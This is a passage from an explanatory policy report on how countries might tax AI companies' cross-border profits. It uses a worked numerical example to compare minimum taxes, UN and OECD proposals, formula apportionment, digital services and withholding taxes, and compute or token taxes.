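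The minimum tax helps A mainly by reducing the gain from profit shifting. If S pays M an extra 40, the group gains 8 overall when B taxes profit at 5 percent, but only 4 with a 15 percent floor. Countries can also adopt the tax without redefining their tax bases. But it does little to replace A's lost revenue, because the top-up goes first to the country that attracted the profit with a low rate.

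### The exemption for American groups

In January 2026 the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the OECD-led tax talks agreed on a "side by side" arrangement (OECD, *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*, 2026). For financial years from 2026 onwards, it exempts groups from the parent-country rule and the backstop if their home country has a comparable minimum tax. The United States was the only country to qualify at the start (EY, 2026). *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026) describes a renewed commitment to domestic top-up taxes as part of what other countries got in return.

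American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes wherever they operate, so B could collect the 60 from M even if M's parent were American. If B chose not to, A could no longer collect it instead. The United States would still tax the group's foreign income under its own rules. Dyrda and colleagues treat that tax and the global minimum tax as substitutes, because only the higher of the two minimum rates affects a company's decisions. The cost of the exemption therefore depends on how close the American minimum rate comes to 15 percent.

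Several leading AI companies are American, so the exemption covers much of the income that worries A. Countries in the talks have promised a review by 2029 to look for signs such as growing profits in low-tax countries without domestic top-up taxes, and companies moving their headquarters to gain an advantage.

The minimum tax appears to reduce investment and output only slightly. Dyrda and colleagues modelled its adoption everywhere except the United States, with American groups exempt. In their model, investment in intangibles such as patents and software falls by 0.4 percent in Europe and 0.2 percent elsewhere outside the United States, and output in both regions falls by about 0.05 percent. US output falls by roughly half as much, because foreign groups bring less technology to their American operations. The results also suggest that the minimum tax, combined with a US tax break on income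 that companies earn abroad from intangibles held at home, strengthens the incentive to keep intangibles in the United States. If companies respond in the same way when deciding where to hold AI models, more of M's profit could end up there, and A would be no better off.

These forecasts come from simulations, and there has been little time to compare them with what companies did because most groups filed their first minimum-tax returns only in mid-2026.

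### Moving part of the profit to customers' countries

Pillar One, the other half of the 2021 agreement that produced the minimum tax, would have given A a share of M's profit directly. It was meant for the world's largest and most profitable groups. The countries where a group has customers would have taxed a quarter of its profit above 10 percent of sales, divided among them in proportion to the group's sales in each country.

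In the example, the group earns 650 on sales of 1,000, so 550 is above the threshold. A quarter of that is 137.5, and A would collect 34.4 in tax on that amount. B would have to give relief so that the group didn't pay tax twice on the same profit.

The best argument for Pillar One is that it leaves ordinary profits alone and divides only unusually high ones, which are more likely to be rent. The plan would also narrow the gap between where companies sell and where they pay tax. Google pays more than 80 percent of its corporate tax in the United States but earns less than half its revenue there, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. The plan's main weakness is political, as it has stalled largely because of American objections. It would also have given A only about an eighth of the 282.5 that A lost. In October 2026 countries asked the OECD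 for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

Many developing countries have put more effort into a rival process at the United Nations, where governments are negotiating a tax convention and a separate protocol on cross-border services. *Gov'ts Want Varied Nexus In UN Treaty's Services Protocol* (Pinner, 2026) reports that governments at the February 2026 talks asked for nexus rules that don't depend on physical presence. The draft protocol of July 2026 would let A tax income from "automated digital services", which include cloud computing and other services that need little human involvement. EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026) notes that negotiators had not yet set the maximum rates for taxing gross payments.

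A company could choose to pay tax on its net profit instead, and the amount collected would then depend on how A calculates that profit. The UN's existing model treaty multiplies a company's local revenue by its profit margin and lets the customer's country tax 30 percent of the result. M makes a profit of 600 on its 850 of sales to S, so A would tax 180 and collect 45. The draft protocol replaces this with a "reasonable allocation" of profit that takes local revenue into account. All of M's revenue in the example comes from A, so A might claim the whole 600 and collect 150, though the protocol's wording leaves plenty of room to argue for an amount between 45 and 150.

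Corporate groups could also reduce the tax they owe in A under the draft. ICTD points out that the draft considers only the profit of the company providing the service, not the rest of its group. M could pay 550 to an affiliate for the right to use the model and report a profit of only 50, on which A would collect 12.5. A group could also place a few employees in A, because the draft could then limit A's claim to the income those employees generate. The UN's model treaty prevents the first method by using the whole group's profit margin when the company belongs to a group.

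The protocol's effect will depend heavily on existing treaties, which cover more than 80 percent of cross-border trade in services. Treaties cover only about 11 percent of low-income countries' service imports, so these countries can already tax more of these payments under their own laws. They might still benefit from the protocol, because most countries that export services give their companies a credit for foreign tax on remote work only if a treaty requires it. Without a credit, M would pay tax twice and might pass the cost on to customers in A.

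The United States has left the talks, so the protocol probably wouldn't oblige it to give credits to American AI companies. The remaining governments began a sixth round in Nairobi on 30 November 2026. They plan three more sessions in 2027 and aim to send final texts to the UN General Assembly that September (Bajpai, 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). A revised draft of the main convention came out on 16 November but left several of the most important questions open (Center for Economic and Social Rights, *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*).

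One of the hardest disputes is whether countries must change their old treaties. The July draft of the convention would require a country to negotiate in good faith if a treaty partner asked for changes that fit the convention. *UN tax convention* (2025), a running account of the talks by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, reports that Ireland spoke in Nairobi for all 27 EU members in favour of optional protocols. Only countries that explicitly accepted a protocol would have to change their existing commitments. If the EU position is adopted, A could gain the right to tax M on paper but be unable to use it, because A's treaty with B would stay in force.

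### A higher rate for the most profitable groups

The Windfall Trust proposes to build a progressive tax from the OECD's two pillars. Governments would gradually raise the minimum rate for the largest and most profitable groups above ordinary national corporate tax rates, perhaps to 25 percent. They would also raise the share of unusually high profit that goes to customers' countries from a quarter to as much as half. Each country would still set its own rates for smaller firms.

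With a half share, A could tax 275 of the group's profit and collect 68.8 on top of S's 12.5. A 25 percent minimum rate would double the top-up on M's profit from 60 to 120, but B would still have the first right to collect it. A would gain indirectly from the higher minimum, because the group would pay at least 25 percent in both countries and so would save nothing by raising S's fee from 850 to 890.

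Moving more profit to customers' countries would change the total tax collected whenever the two countries' rates differ, although the Windfall Trust says it wouldn't. If 137.5 of profit moved from B, which taxes it at 5 percent, to A, which taxes it at 25 percent, total tax would rise by 27.5 before any top-up.

A higher minimum tax rate could raise large sums. The Windfall Trust roughly estimates that a 25 percent minimum would raise at least $400 billion a year worldwide, compared with an OECD estimate of $155 billion to $190 billion for a 15 percent minimum. It also cites EU Tax Observatory estimates that a joint increase from 15 to 21 percent would bring the EU nearly €170 billion a year from the tax, up from about €80 billion. Both estimates for higher rates depend on much wider cooperation than governments have managed so far.

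The strongest argument for the proposal is that AI could concentrate profit in a few very large companies, and that much of this profit would be rent. But total profit is a poor measure of rent. A company that earns 10 billion on 200 billion of capital makes a 5 percent return, which may be barely enough to attract investors. Another that earns 1 billion on 2 billion of capital makes a 50 percent return. Brackets based on total profit would tax the first company at a higher rate. Brackets based on the return on capital would work better, although tax offices would have to value the capital, including what a company spent training its models.

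The Windfall Trust acknowledges that big groups would have a reason to split into smaller companies. AI agents could make splitting easier, because separate companies whose software constantly works together can operate much like one firm. A rule that counts companies with a common owner as one would catch the simplest cases but miss firms connected only by contracts.

### Dividing a group's profit by its sales

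Under formula apportionment, governments add up the profits of all the companies in a group and divide the total among countries according to something they can measure, such as sales, payroll or assets. This removes the need for transfer prices within the group. US states have long divided companies' profits this way.

S and M together earn 650, and their only outside customer lives in A. A formula based entirely on sales would therefore assign the whole 650 to A, which would collect 162.5 in tax, 150 more than it collects from S now. Raising S's fee from 850 to 890 would have no effect, and neither would adding a coordinating company in a tax haven.

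The Tax Justice Network (2025) argues that a formula is a clear and workable way to give lower-income countries a fairer share of taxing rights. In its August 2026 *Submission to Workstream II on Taxation of Income from Cross-Border Services*, it asked UN negotiators to do more work on formulas. AI agents strengthen the case for a formula because they make internal prices more important and harder to check.

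The choice of formula matters because one that counts payroll would cut a country's corporate tax revenue, as well as its wage tax revenue, when agents replace staff there. Suppose sales, payroll and tangible assets each counted for a third, and A had all the group's sales, half its payroll and none of its assets. A would get half the profit and collect 81.3. If agents then replaced all of S's remaining staff, A's share would fall to a third and its revenue to 54.2.

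Counting only sales avoids that problem but leaves B and C with no share of the group's profit, even though B may have paid for the research and C may supply the electricity, so they have little reason to agree. If only A adopted the formula and B kept its present rules, the group would owe A 150 on M's profit of 600 and still owe B 30 on the same profit, unless a treaty prevented A from taxing M.

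Groups can also manipulate a formula by buying other businesses. If the group bought a supermarket chain in B with sales of 9,000 and no profit, its total profit would stay at 650, but only a tenth of its sales would be in A. A's tax would fall from 162.5 to 16.3. Governments could prevent this by applying the formula to each line of business separately, but the group would then have to divide shared costs between the lines, and it could shift profit through the prices they charge each other. The phrase "relevant business activity" in the UN's draft protocol leaves the same problem unresolved.

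### Taxing sales less wages at the border

A destination-based cash-flow tax replaces the corporate tax with a tax levied where a company's customers are. Alan Auerbach, Michael Devereux and other economists developed the modern version. A company pays tax on its sales in the country minus its wages, investment and purchases from domestic suppliers. It can't deduct imports, and it pays no tax on exports.

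S sells for 1,000 and spends 100 on labour. It can't deduct the 850 it pays M, so A taxes 900 at 25 percent and collects 225. In the human version, S would spend 800 on labour, so A would tax 200 and collect 50, the same as under the ordinary corporate tax. This tax raises more when imported software replaces staff, which makes it very attractive in the example.

The tax is almost the same as a VAT with a deduction for wages. A 25 percent tax on S's whole sale would raise 250, and refunding 25 percent of its labour cost would return 25, leaving 225. VAT rates normally apply to the price before tax, so the matching VAT rate would be 33 percent. As wages shrink, the difference between this tax and an ordinary VAT disappears. A country that already has a VAT could get much the same result by raising its rate and cutting payroll taxes.

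Because the tax resembles VAT, extra companies in the chain don't change the total tax, and the fee S pays its affiliate abroad doesn't affect A's revenue. But if the household buys directly from M, there is no company in A to pay the tax, so M has to register and pay it there, as it should for VAT.

The 225 is misleading as a forecast, however, because at the old prices S has only 50 left after paying M and its own staff. Economists who favour the tax expect A's currency to rise in value, because the tax makes imports less attractive and exports more so. If the currency rose by a third, the 850 fee would cost S only 637.5 in A's money. S would then have 262.5 before the tax and 37.5 after it, the same as it keeps under the ordinary corporate tax. M would receive as much as before in B's currency, so A's new tax wouldn't affect M's profit.

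To pay for the imported service, A has to sell something abroad, now or later. If companies in A export goods worth 850 at the old exchange rate, A no longer taxes that revenue and gives up 212.5, which equals the extra tax it collects from S. With balanced trade and a fully flexible currency, A therefore doesn't gain a new share of M's legitimate profit. The lasting gain is that groups can no longer use transfer prices to reduce A's tax.

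The currency might not adjust fully, particularly if A shares it with other countries. M could then cut its fee to 637.5 and bear the cost itself, which is plausible if the household won't pay more and M's own costs are low. If M kept its fee at 850, S would have to raise its price to about 1,283 to earn the same profit after tax. The household would then bear the cost, and A's tax would in effect be a consumption tax.

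Trade law is another obstacle. World Trade Organization rules let countries remove VAT from exports but restrict similar relief from taxes on profit, and the deduction for wages makes it unclear which rule applies. Exporters would also need regular refunds. A company in A that spent 100 on labour and sold everything abroad would be owed a refund of 25. House Republicans proposed a version for the United States in 2016, but importers fought it and party leaders dropped it in 2017.

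### When the customer is an agent too

All the rules that divide profits by sales depend on knowing where the customer is. A household rarely moves to another country to save tax, but its agent can run on a server anywhere. If the law treated the server's location as the customer's, the agent could make purchases while running in a low-tax country, and the household would notice no difference. The formula should therefore use the location of the person or company that owns the account.

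Business customers are harder to assign to a country because companies can choose which affiliate does the buying. Suppose S and M have different owners, and a sales formula gives A the right to tax M's profit of 600 because S is in A. A collects 150. S's parent then sets up a purchasing company in country L, which taxes profit at 5 percent. That company's agents buy the service from M for 850 and resell it to S at the same price. M's customer is now in L, so L collects 30 and A collects nothing from M. The two groups can share the 120 saved in tax, although the household receives the same service and S does the same work.

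Treating a corporate group as one unit doesn't solve this, because the sale from M to the purchasing company is between two groups. The formula has to look through the purchasing company to S, or further down to the household. An independent reseller in L creates the same problem, and M may not know who the reseller's customers are.

The UN's draft protocol uses several tests, including where consumers live, where end users are and where users generate data. With agents, these tests could easily point to different countries. The household lives in A, S's software may run in C, and the purchasing company pays from L. If all three countries can claim the income, M may pay tax several times, but under a strict order of priority companies would know which location to change. ICTD suggests borrowing from the OECD's detailed rules for Pillar One, which cover services that one company pays for and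 somebody elsewhere uses.

A workable rule could ignore the location of the software and of any affiliate that only buys for others. M would trace its sales to the businesses or households that use the service, as far as it reasonably could. Governments could divide the rest of the profit according to each country's share of household spending in the markets M serves. Companies couldn't change that share by moving a server or a purchasing office, so relocating the buyer's agent would no longer reduce anybody's tax bill. The division would sometimes be wrong, since a country where few people use M's model could receive some of M's profit.

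## Taxing digital revenue and cross-border fees without deductions

Country A can't tax much of AI company M's profit without new international rules, and talks on those rules have dragged on for years. But A can act alone by taxing the 850 that seller S pays M. M's profit is abroad, but S pays the fee from A, where the tax office can audit S. The tax office doesn't need to calculate M's profit, because the tax applies to the gross fee, without deductions.

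Two taxes work this way. With a 10 percent withholding tax, S would deduct 85 from its payment, leaving M with 765. With a digital services tax (DST), M would file a return and pay a percentage of its revenue from customers in A. A 3 percent rate would raise 25.5. If M bears the cost, A's total rises from 247.5 to 332.5 with the withholding tax or 273 with the DST, compared with 530 when people did the work.

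A withholding tax also reduces a corporate group's incentive to overprice the internal fee. When B taxes profit at 15 percent, raising the fee by 40 saves the group 4 in profit tax. The withholding tax on the extra 40 is also 4, which cancels the saving unless B gives M a credit for the tax it paid in A.

S has little reason to hide the payment, because it would avoid a tax of 85 but lose a corporate tax deduction worth 212.5. A household that buys directly from M has no such deduction to lose, so A would have to rely on M to file a DST return or require a bank or card company to withhold the tax.

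### How the burden depends on costs

A gross tax takes a very different share of profit from different companies. The share is the tax rate divided by the profit margin.

| Company | Profit as a share of revenue | Share of profit taken by a 3 percent tax | By a 10 percent tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, with a fee of 850 | 71% | 4% | 14% |
| M, after competition cuts its fee to 450 | 44% | 7% | 23% |
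| A rival with a 10 percent margin | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| A reseller with a 2 percent margin | 2% | 150% | 500% |

The reseller earns 20 on sales of 1,000 and owes 30 under the 3 percent tax. It has to raise its price or close.

M is in a stronger position, and a little algebra shows why. If the tax rate is g, the price is p and the cost of serving the customer is c, M keeps

(1 − g) × p − c = (1 − g) × (p − c ÷ (1 − g))

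M therefore sets its price as if its cost had risen from c to c ÷ (1 − g). A 10 percent tax effectively raises its cost from 250 to 278, well below the 850 it charges, so it has little reason to raise the price. A tax of only 3 percent effectively raises the reseller's cost from 980 to 1,010, which is more than it can charge. A gross tax is close to a tax on rent when each extra customer costs very little to serve. It still reduces the reward for building the next model, because M can't deduct what it spends on training.

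M could also use its bargaining power to make S bear the tax. Many contracts require the customer to cover any withholding tax so that the supplier receives the full price. Under such a contract, S would pay 944, of which 94 is tax, and lose 44 on a sale that used to earn it 50. S would have to find a cheaper supplier or charge the household more.

Gross taxes collect money even from companies that make losses. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no US federal corporate income tax. A country that taxes only profits may collect nothing from them for a long time. But a tax on revenue would add to companies' losses, which small competitors would find harder to finance than large ones.

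### A simulated country that imports its AI

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) tests these taxes on a model of a country like the United Kingdom in which a foreign company owns the AI. The simulation has 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world. Half of production combines routine workers with robots, and the other half combines office workers with AI. Over 600 periods, machines come to do about 95 percent of routine tasks and 99 percent of office tasks, on a schedule that Wossnig sets in advance.

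The foreign owner charges a licence fee for its model on top of the cost of computing. Wossnig sets this fee at a quarter of the value added in the AI half of the economy, or about 13 percent of the country's output. Businesses deduct the fee from their profits, and competition drives the return on ordinary machines to zero, so there is no profit left for corporate tax to apply to.

A 15 percent tax on income from robots raises 1.5 percent of output, but does not cover the fee. A 10 percent digital levy on the value AI adds, including the fee, raises 3.7 percent. A 30 percent withholding tax on the fee raises about 3.9 percent. Neither of the last two figures changes when Wossnig assumes that most of the AI servers move abroad.

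These results depend heavily on the set-up. A 30 percent tax on a fee worth 13 percent of output necessarily raises 3.9 percent of output. As the paper acknowledges, server location makes no difference because Wossnig defines both taxes by where customers use the AI. The rates are also much higher than most governments could charge. If nothing else changed, a 10 percent withholding tax would raise 1.3 percent of output and a 3 percent levy about 1.1 percent. Unlike a real DST, Wossnig's levy falls on value added instead of gross revenue, so it avoids the problem of the reseller with thin margins.

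Wossnig then let the foreign owner respond. When the owner can easily book the fee in a low-tax country, the combined revenue from the taxes falls from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output. The owner shifts the fee through the group's accounts, so A would need to define the tax by the customer's location and also police transfer prices.

The owner might also offer less capable AI in a country that taxes it. In the version of the model that assumes this, output settles at about 78 percent of its untaxed level, and the lost output is several times what the taxes collect. Wossnig treats the size of this effect as illustrative, because the model magnifies any lasting loss of output and no country has taxed AI long enough to provide real estimates.

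The simulation also tracks who owns the country's capital. An untaxed foreign owner reinvests its fees and ends up with about 69 percent of the capital stock. The digital levy cuts that to 51 percent, and the withholding tax cuts it to 40 percent if the government pays the proceeds out to residents. These figures assume the owner can spend its fees only on local assets. If it spends them all on the country's exports instead, its share falls to zero.

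The most important assumption is that the fee stays large. If competition from freely available models drives the fee down, customers gain from lower prices and the two taxes raise much less. Wossnig also leaves out tax treaties and trade retaliation, which have determined what happened to most real DSTs.

### Which existing taxes would cover the fee

Most existing DSTs wouldn't apply to S's payment. Governments designed them for companies that earn money from large numbers of people by showing them advertisements, running the marketplaces where they trade, or selling data about them. *New rationales for taxing the digital economy*, a 2025 study of submissions to the OECD, explains that DSTs replace the usual test of physical presence with a test of economic presence, and assign revenue to countries by where customers are. That principle would work well for taxing AI companies, but the lists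 of taxable services don't include selling businesses access to a model.

The latest proposal has the same gap. *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a proposed EU-wide levy on online advertising, digital marketplaces and sales of user data, which would apply to companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million and EU digital revenue above €50 million. M could exceed both thresholds many times over and still owe nothing on the 850.

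| Tax | Main services covered | Would it cover the 850? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2 percent | Search engines, social media, marketplaces | No | In force |
| France, Italy and Spain, 3 percent | Advertising, platforms, user data | No | In force |
| Austria, 5 percent | Online advertising | No | In force |
| Proposed EU tax, 3 percent | Advertising, marketplaces, user data | No | Under negotiation |
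| Canada, 3 percent | Marketplaces, advertising, social media, user data | No | Repealed in 2026 |
| India, 2 percent | Online sales by foreign companies | Probably | Repealed in 2024 |
| Pakistan, 5 percent | Digitally ordered goods and services | Yes, as written | Foreign sellers exempted in 2025 |

The broadest taxes have fared worst. *Digital Services Taxes as Actually Implemented* compares three regimes and finds that India's had the widest scope. India has since withdrawn both its 2 percent levy on online sales and its separate levy on advertising. In July 2025, during trade talks with Washington, Pakistan announced an exemption from its tax for foreign sellers. The *Digital Services Tax (DST) Tracker* (2026) from NFTC, an American business group, still lists Pakistan's tax as in force, using information from September 2025. The tracker also lists a Turkish tax on sales of digital content,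 which might cover some AI services.

AI companies can still owe a DST on other income. A company that shows advertisements in a free chatbot would have taxable advertising revenue. A marketplace where agents hire other agents might count as a platform, but the tax would normally apply only to its commission. If a marketplace introduced S to M and kept 10 percent of the 850, a 3 percent DST would raise only 2.55.

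Agents could also shrink the revenue these taxes cover now. An agent that compares suppliers for a household doesn't need to look at advertisements, so companies may spend less on them. A government could respond by adding model access to its list of taxable services, but it would then have to decide how to treat accounting software sold with a built-in model for a single price.

### What the taxes raise and who bears them

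DSTs have raised modest sums. CCIA, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, cites an estimate that the European taxes raised more than $9 billion between 2020 and 2024. The UK's National Audit Office found that the British tax raised £358 million in its first year, about 90 percent of it from five corporate groups. According to Stanciuc, the European Commission expects the EU-wide tax to raise about €5.9 billion a year. That is roughly 0.03 percent of the EU's GDP, less than a hundredth of what the digital levy raises in Wossnig's simulation.

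Large platforms have passed on at least some of the cost. Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2 percent after the UK introduced its 2 percent tax, and Google added a 2 percent charge to bills for advertisements shown in the UK. Google's charge may overstate how much of the tax it passed on, because advertisers bid for space in auctions and can bid less if they expect a surcharge.

A 2019 forecast by Deloitte's French affiliate Taj put 55 percent of the burden of France's tax on consumers, 40 percent on businesses that use the platforms and 5 percent on the large digital companies. The forecast was commissioned by CCIA and made before France had collected any of the tax. The result shouldn't carry over directly to M, whose costs are low relative to its price.

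CCIA objects that DSTs discriminate against American companies, and also that European sellers, app developers and advertisers end up paying them. Both complaints can be partly true, but the more of the tax the platforms pass on, the less it costs them. Likewise, if M passes on the whole 25.5, A has in effect taxed its own businesses and households.

### Trade threats

The United States regards DSTs as an attack on its companies, and several governments have yielded to its pressure. Canada stopped collecting its tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Parliament approved the repeal in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026), and CCIA reports that Canada will refund all payments. Malaysia and other Southeast Asian countries agreed not to tax American social media platforms (Bloomberg Government's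 *It's Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System* (2026)). Turkey has also yielded, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polska idzie śladem Francji i Wielkiej Brytanii* (2026).

Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff* (2026) reported that Trump threatened in June 2026 to impose a "100% TARIFF on any and all Goods" from any country that imposes a DST on American companies. The UK's DST raised about £800 million in 2024-25, while British companies sell roughly £60 billion of goods a year to the United States, so even a tariff far below 100% could cost the UK more than the tax raises.

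Trump may find it hard to act as quickly as he promised. The Supreme Court struck down his emergency tariffs in February 2026, and the 10 percent tariff he announced in response could last only 150 days. Section 301 of the Trade Act is a slower route, because it lets the government retaliate against unfair foreign practices only after an investigation. Wossnig recounts that American investigations of DSTs between 2019 and 2021 led to tariffs of 25 percent, which the government then suspended.

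Some countries have kept their digital taxes. The UK did so despite a separate threat in April 2026. Writing for the campaign group Tax Justice UK, Lacey (2026) argues in *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* that the tax matters more now that Washington is weakening international tax agreements. France has kept its rate at 3 percent despite parliamentary votes to raise it. Poland and Belgium have been preparing taxes of their own. In 2025, Germany's government promised a policy paper on a digital levy, but it hadn't published the paper by mid-November 2026, according to Turki (2026) in *While Germany waits, big tech's tax gap grows*.

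An EU-wide tax would make it harder for Washington to pressure countries one at a time, but every member state has to agree to it. *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* (Kitson, 2026) lists Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands as reluctant. After EU leaders discussed the tax in late November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said it had "broad support" (The Brussels Times, *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*, 2026). The summit still ended without a deal on the budget that the tax would help fund (Euronews, *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?*, 2026).

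### Treaty limits on withholding

Tax treaties can prevent A from collecting the full 85. Wossnig notes that treaties commonly cap withholding on royalties and dividends at rates between the low single digits and the mid-teens. The OECD's model treaty lets only the recipient's country tax royalties. A cap of 5 percent would reduce A's revenue on the fee to 42.5, and the OECD's rule would reduce it to zero.

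The 850 may not be a royalty. A royalty is a payment for the right to exploit something, for example by copying a program and selling the copies. S only sends requests to M's model and uses the answers, so most treaties would treat its payment as M's ordinary business income, which A can't tax unless M has a permanent establishment there. In 2021, India's Supreme Court similarly ruled that typical payments to foreign software suppliers weren't royalties, so Indian customers didn't have to withhold tax on them.

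Companies can also choose which treaty applies. If A has no treaty with B, M could license its model to S through a company in another country whose treaty with A caps the tax at 5 percent. Many treaties now deny the lower rate to companies that exist mainly to obtain it. A's tax office would have to show that the licensing company does little besides obtain the lower rate, which is hard if that company's agents handle real contracts and customer requests.

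Low-income countries have more freedom because treaties cover so few of the services they import. Most rich countries would need many years to change their treaties one by one, which is partly why they chose DSTs. They describe DSTs as taxes on revenue that fall outside treaties on income. But M's home country usually gives no credit for a DST, so M pays it on top of its ordinary profit tax.

### Taxing every sale

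A government could tax every company on its whole revenue. This would avoid arguments about which digital services to tax and remove the complaint that the tax singles out American companies. But a general turnover tax falls on every sale in a supply chain with no credit for tax paid earlier, a problem that VAT was designed to fix.

Suppose S, M and data centre D are all in A, which charges 1 percent on turnover and gives no deductions.

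| | Tax on D's 250 | Tax on M's 850 | Tax on S's 1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate companies | 2.5 | 8.5 | 10 | 21 |
| M and D merge | 0 | 8.5 | 10 | 18.5 |
| All three merge | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

By merging, the three companies save 11 in tax without changing what they do for the household. S could also save tax without a merger by running its own agents, even if they cost a little more than M's service.

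Germany taxed most sales at 4 percent without deductions until 1968, when it switched to VAT, partly because the old tax favoured companies that carried out every step themselves. Merging factories and their staff was slow and expensive, but companies whose work consists mostly of software could combine more easily, so the same tax would probably distort their choices more.

Narrower gross taxes can have this flaw too. The DST that the European Commission proposed in 2018 exempted sales within a corporate group. If a DST on model access had the same exemption, M could eliminate the 25.5 by buying S. A withholding tax would still apply after the purchase if M and S remained separate companies, because it normally covers payments between affiliates.

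### Two older proposals

In 2000 Edgar Feige, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed taxing every automated payment. Banks would deduct a total of about 0.6 percent from the two sides of each transaction, including trades in shares and bonds, and the revenue would replace most American taxes. The rate could be so low because financial trades account for most of the money that changes hands.

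That trading is also easy to discourage. A bank that expects to earn 0.01 percent on a trade won't make it if the tax is 0.6 percent. Feige allowed for a large fall in trading, but if the fall were larger than he assumed, the rate would have to rise, which would drive away still more trades. Replacing nearly every existing tax with one that depended on such an uncertain forecast would have been very risky. Feige presented the plan in 2005 to a presidential panel on tax reform, which didn't recommend it.

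Brazil showed that banks can collect a tax like this on a smaller scale. It charged 0.38 percent on most withdrawals and payments from bank accounts until the end of 2007, when the Senate refused to renew the tax. The tax raised substantial revenue, but like a turnover tax, it built up with each payment along a chain of companies.

Agents would make Feige's tax easier to avoid. At 0.6 percent, the three payments in the example raise 12.6, or 6 if the companies merge. Companies could also reduce the tax without merging, by offsetting their debts. If S owes M 850 and M owes S 800 for client data, their agents can transfer only the difference of 50, which cuts the tax on their dealings from 9.9 to 0.3.

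In the 1990s, the Canadian economist Arthur Cordell proposed a "bit tax" on the volume of data that travels over telecommunications networks. The economist Luc Soete, who chaired an EU expert group, argued for studying it. They worried that governments would lose track of sales once people bought music, software and advice as data. Network operators could measure the traffic and collect the tax.

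The amount of data is a poor measure of its value, however. At a millionth of a cent per bit, a rate discussed at the time, the tax would be $400 on a 5-gigabyte film and 80 cents on a year's bookkeeping, which might take up 10 megabytes. Better compression would cut both amounts. If S's agents ran in the same data centre as M's model, most of their traffic would never cross a public network and so would go untaxed.

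The European Commission rejected the bit tax in 1997, reasoning that VAT already applied to the sales Cordell and Soete were worried about. In 1998, the US Congress put a moratorium on new taxes aimed specifically at the internet.

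## Taxing compute, tokens and data centres

The bit tax would have applied to the amount of data sent across a network. Newer proposals would tax something closer to the work that AI does. A compute tax falls on computing hardware or its use, and a token tax falls on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads and produces. Both would collect money even from AI companies that make no profit, and neither depends on anyone earning a wage.

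The choice of what to measure also affects which country gets the money. In the example, data centre D sells 250 of computing to AI company M. A 10 percent tax on that sale raises 25, which country C collects because D is located there. Country A gets none of it, although it lost 282.5 when agents took over the work.

### What to measure and who pays

The table shows a 10 percent tax on each possible measure, assuming that D's costs of 200 include 100 for chips and 60 for electricity.

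| What the tax measures | Who pays | Where the figures come from | Yield | Who collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | D | Customs records and invoices | 10 | C |
| Electricity | D | The power company's meter | 6 | C |
| Computing time | D | D's bills to M | 25 | C |
| Tokens or model revenue, all customers | M | M's bills to S | 85 | A, if the tax follows the customer |
| Tokens in final use only | M | M's bills to households | 0 | Nobody |

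The tax in the last row raises nothing because the household buys bookkeeping from seller S, not tokens from M, and S's own purchase of tokens is an intermediate use. The tax in the row above raises as much as a 10 percent withholding tax on the same fee and would probably provoke the same American trade threats as a DST.

Ramzanali sorts a similar set of options for the United States by who would pay. Data centre operators would pay taxes on electricity, equipment or gross receipts. Chip importers and exporters would pay a tariff or fee. AI companies and their business customers would pay taxes on tokens or AI revenue. The list also includes a cloud computing tax, which could help a country like A because a government can charge it where the customer is. Chicago already taxes cloud software that businesses use in the city, even if the servers are elsewhere.

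Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax on electricity encourages data centres to save power, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages them to keep their demand steady. Power companies already measure electricity use, but their meters don't show how much of it goes to AI. The same data centre may also run a search engine and store photographs, so a tax on all its electricity would fall on those services too.

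### The case for these taxes

A tax office would have few companies to deal with, because a handful of firms design the most advanced chips and a small number of cloud companies run most large data centres. Data centres are also hard to hide, and they need a grid connection, which the electricity supplier meters.

An opinion article in The American Prospect argues that a token tax is feasible because AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers. Cloud companies also record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training a model or running one.

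Another argument is that the compute tax's base would grow as agents trade with each other. Suppose three more agents join the chain between M and S, and each uses computing worth 20 to check and repackage M's work. Total computing rises from 250 to 310, and a 10 percent compute tax raises 31 instead of 25. VAT on the household's purchase stays at 200.

That growth is only partly good, because the household gets nothing extra from the three agents. But a compute tax works much better than a turnover tax when steps are added. If the three agents only resold M's output, they would use hardly any computing and the compute tax would stay at about 25. A 10 percent tax on every sale of tokens, with no deductions, would rise from 85 to 340.

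Taxes on chips and electricity also continue to apply after a merger. If M bought D, there would no longer be a sale of 250 to tax, but the data centre would still need the same chips and power.

Some supporters want the tax mainly to change how companies choose between people and software. Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots because the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. In country A, a worker who costs an employer 100 takes home 65. An AI service priced at 90 would replace that worker, even though the worker might do the job for 65 if A didn't tax wages. A token tax would reduce this bias against hiring people. Cutting wage taxes would do the same without making software more expensive, but A would lose even more revenue.

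### Checking the token count

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a way to audit a token tax. The tax would be a percentage of what a customer pays for tokens, so at 10 percent M would owe 10 cents for each dollar it charged. The cloud company that runs M's model would check M's figures and tell the government how much tax M owed.

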